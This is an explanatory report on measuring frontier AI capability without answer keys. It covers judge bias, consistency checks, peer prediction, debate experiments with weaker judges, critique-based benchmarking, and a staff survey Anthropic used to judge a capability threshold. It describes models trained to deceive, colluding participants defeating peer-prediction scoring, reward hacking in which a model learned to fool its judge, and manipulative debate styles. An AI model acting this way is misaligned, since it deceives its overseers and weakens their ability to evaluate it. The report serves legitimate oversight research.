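Take two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 3%, which makes 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway from 52% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

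Nine AI judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

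The study can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. It also isn't fully independent of the work by Kim and colleagues, because both use results from the same public leaderboard. Both found that errors become more alike as models improve, which reduces the benefit of using a panel of AI judges. Three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time reach the right majority verdict 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is right 90% of the time, the same as a single judge.

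### How many true labels a judge can save

Testers can correct a biased judge if they have some true labels, meaning answers that reliable experts have marked. Even an accurate judge needs this correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that on yes-or-no questions, a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 84% of the questions. Model A is right on all of those and half of the rest, so its true score is 92%. Model B is right on everything. With the judge's answers as the key, A scores 92%, because it shares the judge's mistakes on the last 8%. B scores only 84%, because it loses a mark wherever the judge is wrong. A tester who used this judge to follow a series of improving models would see their scores fall.

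High agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. If a judge is right 85% of the time, its errors may all raise one model's score and lower another's, by up to 15 points each. Unless the tester knows more about the errors, the ranking is reliable only for models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

The correction works as follows. Let s be 1 if an answer is truly right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The testers have true labels for n randomly chosen answers, and verdicts for those and for a very large number of others. Without the judge, they would simply average s over the n answers, and the variance of that estimate would be Var(s) ÷ n. The judge helps them allow for luck in the sample. If it approves 85% of the labelled answers but only 82% of all answers, the labelled ones were probably a little easy, and the testers should lower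 their estimate:

estimate = average s − λ × (average v on labelled answers − average v on all answers)

The weight λ determines how much to lower it. With enough unlabelled answers, the last average is practically exact, and the variance of the estimate is:

variance = [Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, v) + λ² Var(v)] ÷ n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, v) ÷ Var(v). Substituting that value leaves Var(s) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. To reach the same precision without the judge, the testers would need more labels by a factor of:

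saving factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the model and the judge are each 90% accurate, and the judge is equally likely to err on right and wrong answers. The judge then approves 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. The covariance of s and v is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.072, and their variances are 0.09 and 0.1476. This makes ρ² equal to 0.072² ÷ (0.09 × 0.1476), or 0.39, and the saving factor about 1.64. To measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point, testers need 900 labels without the judge and about 550 with it. The best weight λ is 0.49. At full weight (λ = 1), the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one made without the judge.

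Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so a judge saves at most half of the labels. If the model is wrong on 10% of the questions and the judge makes just as many mistakes, the judge's verdicts are most useful when it catches every wrong answer and all its mistakes are false alarms. Even then it flags 20% of the answers, and only half of the flagged answers are wrong, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. As the model's error rate falls towards zero, the factor approaches 2.

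The proof assumes that the labels are correct and come from a random sample, that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that the correction method is unbiased and does not model which questions are hard for the judge. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. This last condition fails where checking is much easier than solving. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. The limit of 2 also holds for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, at least with the correction described here.

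In practice the savings were mostly smaller. On MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false approvals into the estimate. A method that assumes limits on those rates could beat a factor of 2, but only if the limits also hold for the new model. Kim and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since their judges treated stronger and weaker models differently. No correction helps where experts can't supply reliable labels.

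### Contradictions that prove an error

Testers can find some errors without an answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

A chess position has the same value to the player about to move if the colours are swapped and the board is turned round. Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, rates both versions the same. Its ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 400,000 positions from real games, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in about 0.01%. Leela did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which can also be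 rotated or reflected without changing their value. Its ratings of these differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance.

The number of failures testers find depends on how hard they look. When the researchers bred positions to maximise contradictions, instead of drawing them at random, they found up to nine times as many serious contradictions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Leela would still beat any grandmaster despite these errors. A model can therefore be superhuman on average and badly wrong in particular cases, which matters if a threshold concerns safety or reliability.

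Fluri and colleagues tested AI legal decisions by changing details that should not affect the decision, or should push it in only one direction. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it to the same person with a worse record. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

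Forecasts have to obey the rules of probability. The chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 100%. Rephrasing a question shouldn't change the answer, and the forecast world record for the 100 metres can't get slower from one year to the next. Conditional forecasts must also satisfy Bayes' rule, so P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

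| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rephrasing changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule results in the last row look worse than they are because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 already counts as a serious violation. Even so, GPT-4 improved much less on this rule than on the others. Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question reduced violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rephrasing rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That increase is only about five questions out of 104, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement extended to rephrased questions.

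Later work measures contradictions between forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, though the second event can't happen without the first. Someone who could bet at those odds would buy a ticket that pays $1 on the first event for 40 cents, sell one on the second for 50 cents, and keep at least 10 cents whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this kind of measure. Across the forecasting systems it tested, results on some of its checks correlated strongly with the Brier score, so the more consistent systems also tended to be more accurate.

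Papers disagree about how consistent newer models are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence of substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when a model gets each question separately. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks: whether they gave a higher bitcoin price a lower probability than a lower price, and whether their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning a title, were consistent with each other. These checks may be easier than checks on separate questions because they compare outcomes of a single event, which a model can probably weigh side by side.

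A contradiction proves there is an error but doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the election example, it could be either forecast or both. The contradiction does give a minimum size for the error. If a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 130%, at least one of them is 15 points or more from the true chance.

Consistency, by contrast, doesn't prove that answers are true, so passing any number of checks can't show that a model has reached a threshold of accuracy. A program that rates every chess position as a draw passes all the chess checks but can't play chess. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the first two rules in the table. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is useful for comparing forecasters before events have happened, but it could weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks, since a model can become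 more consistent without learning anything about the world.

### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction uses the relation between different models' answers. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody could check, such as reviews. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely each answer is. Model A earns points if reading its answer helps the predictor to anticipate model B's:

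A's score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose the predictor gives B's answer a probability of 20% before reading A's answer and 60% after. A earns log(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. If reading A's answer had lowered the probability to 10%, A would have earned about −0.7. Each model's total comes from repeating this calculation with every other participant, without using an answer key.

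Game theory guarantees that if all the models share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, and everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying or leaving information out. Other stable patterns of behaviour are possible, but none has a higher expected score. Models trained on different data won't share all their beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups of participants and predictors. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to models that try to maximise the score or have been trained to.

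The experiments cover about 37,000 questions in 85 fields. Among three Llama models, larger ones tended to score higher, as they should. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then rewarded it with peer prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. In telling honest answers from deceptive ones, AI judges did worse than guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with predictors more than 100 times smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself and must rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and earns a lower score.

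This is attractive for measuring models that no available judge can match, but the results varied widely. The correlation between average scores and true accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Mathematics, one of the method's strongest fields, is one where testers already have other ways to check answers. Results also depended on the predictor. On individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so the larger predictor tended to give wrong answers higher scores. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the predictor by trying several on questions with known answers. That still requires a small answer key, and the predictor that works best on those questions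 may not work best on harder ones.

Participants can also defeat the method by colluding. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models outscored honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. The method was harder to defeat with a much smaller predictor, but Qiu and colleagues leave collusion unsolved.

Shared errors could do similar damage even when every model is honest, because the theorem counts an answer as honest if it reports what the model believes. Suppose four models have learned the same misconception and a fifth knows better. Seeing an answer from one of the four helps the predictor anticipate the other three, whereas the fifth model's answer misleads it about all four. The fifth model is therefore likely to get the lowest score, even though it is right. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can still do well, because someone who understands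 a tricky problem can often predict the mistakes others will make. They also found that the method still worked with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. But those experiments tested whether the method detects deception, and a sincere mistake that most models share is harder to detect. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% suggests that such mistakes are common.

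Peer prediction scores are also relative. They can show that one model is better than another in the same group, but not that either has reached a particular level. To determine when a model crossed a threshold, testers would have to include a participant whose level they know, such as a human expert. Even then, the score would depend on who else was in the group. The fifth model would have the best chance if it could show a judge exactly where the other four went wrong.

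## Experiments with debate and critique in front of weaker judges

When one model is right and its rivals share a mistake, the judge must be able to follow the correct model's objection. Researchers can't use superhuman answers to measure how well a judge does this, because nobody could check the rulings. They instead use questions whose answers they know, in the kind of experiment GPQA was made for. They withhold the answers from a human or AI judge who knows less than the models, then count how often the judge reaches the right one.

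### A judge who knows less than the models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes sandwiching, a design that grew out of a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the weaker group works with the model to try to match the stronger group. For example, people with no medical training could use a model to answer medical questions, and researchers would mark their answers against doctors' answers.

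Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using a fixed answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered questions under a time limit with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The instructions suggested asking it for quotations and searching the story to check that they were real, or asking for the best arguments for and against each option. They also warned that the chatbot tended not to contradict itself, and suggested resetting it occasionally. People with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

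In this design the participants have to find the model's errors themselves. Debate gives that job to a second model.

### Settling a dispute one step at a time

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. When competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

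The theory explains how a judge can settle a dispute about work too long to check. Suppose Alice says a calculation of a million steps ends in 7, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If Bob accepts it, they must disagree about the second half, and if he rejects it, they disagree about the first. They split the disputed half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's final result is wrong, Bob can always narrow the dispute to a false step. If it is right and she reports honestly, Bob loses because any step he disputes will be correct.

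Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with a feasible amount of computing time who checks answers directly can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a function computed by a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

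These results rest on assumptions that real debates may not meet. Bob has to find the false half each time, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding a flawed part may take far more computation than producing one. The 2018 result avoids this by assuming that both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, which no real model can.

Doubly-efficient debate, a later method by Jonah Brown-Cohen and others, requires less work from the debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. Alice claims that a random process answers "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. She steps through the process one bit at a time, stating the probability of each next bit, and Bob can stop her at any point. The judge then settles only the disputed probability, with the help of an outside source of answers. Both debaters do only a feasible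 amount of work, and the judge consults the source relatively few times.

That source stands for human judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which addresses arguments built to hide their flaws, treats each query to it as asking a person one particular question. The mathematics can keep those questions few and small, but experiments are needed to find out whether people answer them correctly. The guarantees also apply only to debaters trained to play the game well, whereas most of the experiments below instruct existing models to debate without training them to do so.

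### Debates over a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judge weaker by withholding the story each question was about. The stories were science fiction of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word), and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge saw only their arguments. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

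For comparison, some judges answered without help. Others, in a setup called consultancy, questioned a single AI adviser. The experimenters told the adviser to defend the right answer in half of the trials and the wrong one in the other half.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

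Debate closed 63% of the accuracy gap between an AI judge with no help and one that had the story (28 of 44.5 percentage points). For human judges, it closed at least 70% of the gap. The accuracy figure for people who had the story, 89%, comes from another study. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

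Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasive models are harder to judge. When each debater wrote up to 16 drafts and used the most persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more than its opponent. When a single adviser did the same, judges became less accurate. These results are encouraging for debate, though the program that checked quotations surely helped. The researchers say that without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

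The judges in this experiment did not have the text, so a debater could help them by quoting the right passage. Their situation differs from that of a mathematician who has the full text of a superhuman proof but cannot follow it.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and the graduate science questions of GPQA, the debaters and judge had the same information, and the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model.

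Debate beat the single adviser on every task, but Kenton and colleagues admit that the adviser was an easy opponent because it argued for a wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers the question without help is harder to beat. Debate did better than this when the judge couldn't see the article, but no better than showing the judge the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave a small advantage or none. Much of what Khan and colleagues measured may therefore have been the debaters' skill at finding the right passage.

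Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Judges then believed the model as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, judges were much better at rejecting the model's choice when it was wrong, and slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The paper measures the judge by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column of the table gives the gain over an adviser that defends its own solution without a critic.

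| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points |

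The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain the gains. It is almost the same for the first two pairs, yet one judge gained 14 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) and the other hardly anything. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a tester can check both conditions with little effort before relying on a judge.

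Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs. Approving wrong solutions makes a model seem to cross a capability threshold too early. A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how fast oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with a rating of its general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. On that evidence, a weak judge is a bigger problem than a strong debater. On one of the other three question sets, neither rating changed much with ability.

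They then used lines fitted to the ratings to calculate what would happen in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Nobody ran such a chain. With a total gap of 400 Elo points and the best number of links, debate would succeed at every link 51.7% of the time, and less often if the models at the top were stronger. That rate is not reassuring, because a judge who guessed would be right in half of all two-sided debates.

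### Models that set each other's examinations

All these experiments used an answer key to score the judge. Marro and colleagues removed the key and used criticism to rank the models themselves, for cases where people can no longer write or mark frontier questions. In their protocol, critique-resilient benchmarking, an answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid witness against it within a fixed budget. They compare this to a court accepting a claim because no challenger has shown it to be wrong.

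One experiment tested eight models on mathematics. Four were among the strongest of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) and four were weaker (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Each model had to write one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas, for 352 questions in total. Claude's question on algebraic geometry, for example, asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴.

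A model could win easily by asking something unanswerable, so the other seven models check every question for defects and the answer from the model that wrote it for errors. A single upheld objection disqualifies the question. Each model had up to five attempts in each area. In the end, 271 of the 352 questions passed. The four strongest models each got all 44 of their questions through, and GPT-3.5 got 8.

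The other seven models then answer each surviving question, which gave 1,897 pairings of a question and a model. If the answering model gives up, the author wins. Otherwise the author either accepts the answer or alleges that it is wrong or too obscure to check. An allegation must include a witness, such as a counterexample or the line where the proof fails. The two models can argue about the allegation for up to five turns each, and then the six models not involved vote on it. A unanimous ruling stands. Otherwise the allegation goes to a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who rules on the alleged error and doesn't have to certify the whole solution.

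Few cases needed a human ruling. Authors accepted 1,201 answers outright. The AI panels upheld 566 allegations, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people, who also ruled on 17 disputes from the screening. Preliminary runs and earlier attempts at questions required another 125 rulings. The labelling took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per ruling if that total covers all 186.

Marro and colleagues turn the wins and losses into scores with the same logistic function that underlies the Epoch index and METR's time horizons:

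chance that an answer survives = σ(β − α − δ)

β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β is 2 and α is 1, the model survives an average question from that author 73% of the time. It survives a question with δ = 1 half the time, and one with δ = −1 88% of the time. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,897 results, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

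α combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to spot errors. The results can't separate the two, because when an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed a mistake.

The rankings by β agree fairly well with those from three mathematics contests. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025. Much of this agreement could come from separating strong models from weak ones. The four strong models all scored above 80% on every contest, and the four weak ones all scored below 30%. A ranking that put the strong group above the weak group and shuffled the order within each would average a correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore confirms that the method can distinguish models as far apart as GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence that the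 method can distinguish close rivals such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Testers need to separate close rivals when they want to know which model crossed a threshold first.

The scores do predict new results within the experiment. They correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on a fifth of the questions after being fitted to the other four-fifths, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome. The large gap between the two groups of models probably also explains much of this accuracy.

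### How much an unrefuted answer proves

How far survival overstates a model's accuracy depends on how many errors the critics miss. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, and critics catch a share c of its wrong answers and never strike down a right one, then:

share of answers that survive = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If a model is right half the time and critics catch 80% of its errors, it appears to be right 60% of the time, and one in six of the surviving answers is wrong. If better critics catch 95% of the errors, the same answers score 52.5%. A tester with a 55% threshold would first announce that the model had crossed it and later have to retract that.

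Marro and colleagues consider this dependence on the critics a strength, because testers can rerun old questions against new critics instead of writing a new test. This is an advantage over an answer key, whose errors can go unnoticed for years, but it also makes any date recorded for crossing a threshold provisional. The scores are also relative to the pool of models, because the researchers fix the average β at zero. Adding a stronger model lowers the other models' scores, so a threshold on β, like one on peer prediction scores, needs a participant of known ability in the pool.

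To estimate how many wrong answers slipped through, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. Each contradiction means that at least one wrong answer survived. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% in pairs of the four strongest models. The low rate among strong models suggests that few of their wrong answers survived, if their errors are independent. But Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and this check misses errors that both models share.

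A mistake shared by the author and the critics could also pass the screening. The author would give the wrong answer, the critics would see no error in it, and the question would enter the test. If a better model then answered correctly, the author would judge that answer wrong, and the panel might too. The correct answer would most likely be accepted if the dispute reached a person, which requires at least one panel member to disagree with the rest.

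Mathematics is close to the best case for this method because critics can often isolate an error in a single step. Marro and colleagues expect the method to suit algorithms as well, but they warn against extending it to ethics, creative writing or policy, where critics can point to fewer specific errors that a judge can check.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most of these experiments use weak models instead. Marro and colleagues argue, optimistically, that since GPT-3.5 can judge disputes about GPT-5.2's answers, human mathematicians should be able to do the same for the next generation of models.

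Part of their evidence is that the rankings barely changed when weak models replaced the human judges, with correlations of 0.98 to 1. But the rankings could hardly have moved, because humans had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results. Even replacing those 44 decisions with coin flips would have changed only about 1% of the results.

A more informative result is that weak models usually gave the same rulings as people on the same disputes. Judged against GPT-5.4's opinion, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts as a critic were right. That 95% seems to cover only the errors it alleged, because the F1 scores published with the agreement rates are almost exactly what they would be if verdicts of "no error" were left out. If so, GPT-3.5 is usually right when it alleges an error, but the 95% doesn't measure how many errors it misses.

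Weak judges may also have had an easier task than checking mathematics, because they were instructed to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation of the error. In one published dispute, a model had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator and admitted it when challenged. A judge could have upheld that allegation without understanding the mathematics, although GPT-3.5 ruled for the defender while explaining that the criticism was valid. Current models concede quite readily, but a model trained to win its disputes might not.

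In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model acting as judge and providing the only reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, and the judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it won nearly every dispute by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

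People and weak models also respond differently to debate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people beat AI judges under every arrangement, so results with AI judges may understate what people can do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges directly. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with about 50% after advice from a single adviser.

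The improvement is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. A debate that confused people into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages fit 38 and 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing could plausibly produce 53. Debate's lead over the single adviser was about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

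Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges with no planted beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. These models knew far more about the subjects than the human judges did, so they had less to gain. Still, debate made none of the three small models more accurate, and these were the judges furthest below the debater in capability.

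The best way to help a judge also seems to depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that when two advisers worked through their differences instead of debating, the weakest judges gained 6.3% on average and stronger ones lost about 3%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges gained more from a single adviser who was right than from a debate, but lost a lot when the adviser was wrong. A protocol tuned on small models may therefore work poorly for people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right, although the researchers had selected debates that already swayed at least one AI model.

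Weak models are useful for finding protocols that fail, since they are cheap to run and their failures are easy to count. Their successes are harder to generalize to people judging superhuman work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 were trained on much of the same human mathematics, so the terms GPT-5.2 uses to state an error at least appear in GPT-3.5's training data. A one-line witness such as "Try n = 40" works because anyone can check it by multiplying. A superhuman proof could rest on concepts that no person has, and then the judge might not understand even a one-line witness.

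A closer test would involve both people who can verify the answers and people who can't. Researchers could ask first-year students to rule on alleged errors in research mathematics, where professors know the correct answers. They could then repeat the test with schoolchildren to see how much less a judge can know than the work requires before the rulings are no better than guesses.

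## Deciding on a threshold from surveys, trials and access to company data

If a developer's safety policy ties safeguards to a capability threshold, the developer has to decide whether a model ready for release has crossed it, even though researchers don't yet know how far they can trust a weak judge. In 2026 the evidence for such decisions came increasingly from staff surveys, trials with human participants, and outsiders with access to a company's internal data.

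### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Once a model crosses it, the company must identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue unintended goals and explain how it has reduced them. Anthropic had used automated research tasks to show that earlier models fell below the threshold, because a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher.

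According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 passed most of these tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. One task was to speed up low-level machine learning code, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of tools but less than half that with the standard tools, so a tester who tried only the standard tools would have concluded that it fell short. Oddly, it narrowly missed the pass mark on a test for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard programming problems when it needed more than 22.5.

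Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around the model. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with this one. It reports that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model already was, or was likely to become, such a replacement.

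METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the faults of this method, the most serious of which is the choice of answers. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, the survey would still have produced a unanimous "unlikely", though few people would consider a 40% chance low enough to safely rule something out.

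The follow-up could also shift the results only towards lower risk, because Anthropic questioned the five people whose answers implied more risk but not the eleven others, any of whom might have misread the question too. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of them never directly answered the question again, so the accurate count is 15 people who said "unlikely" and one unclear reply. The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance, since the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

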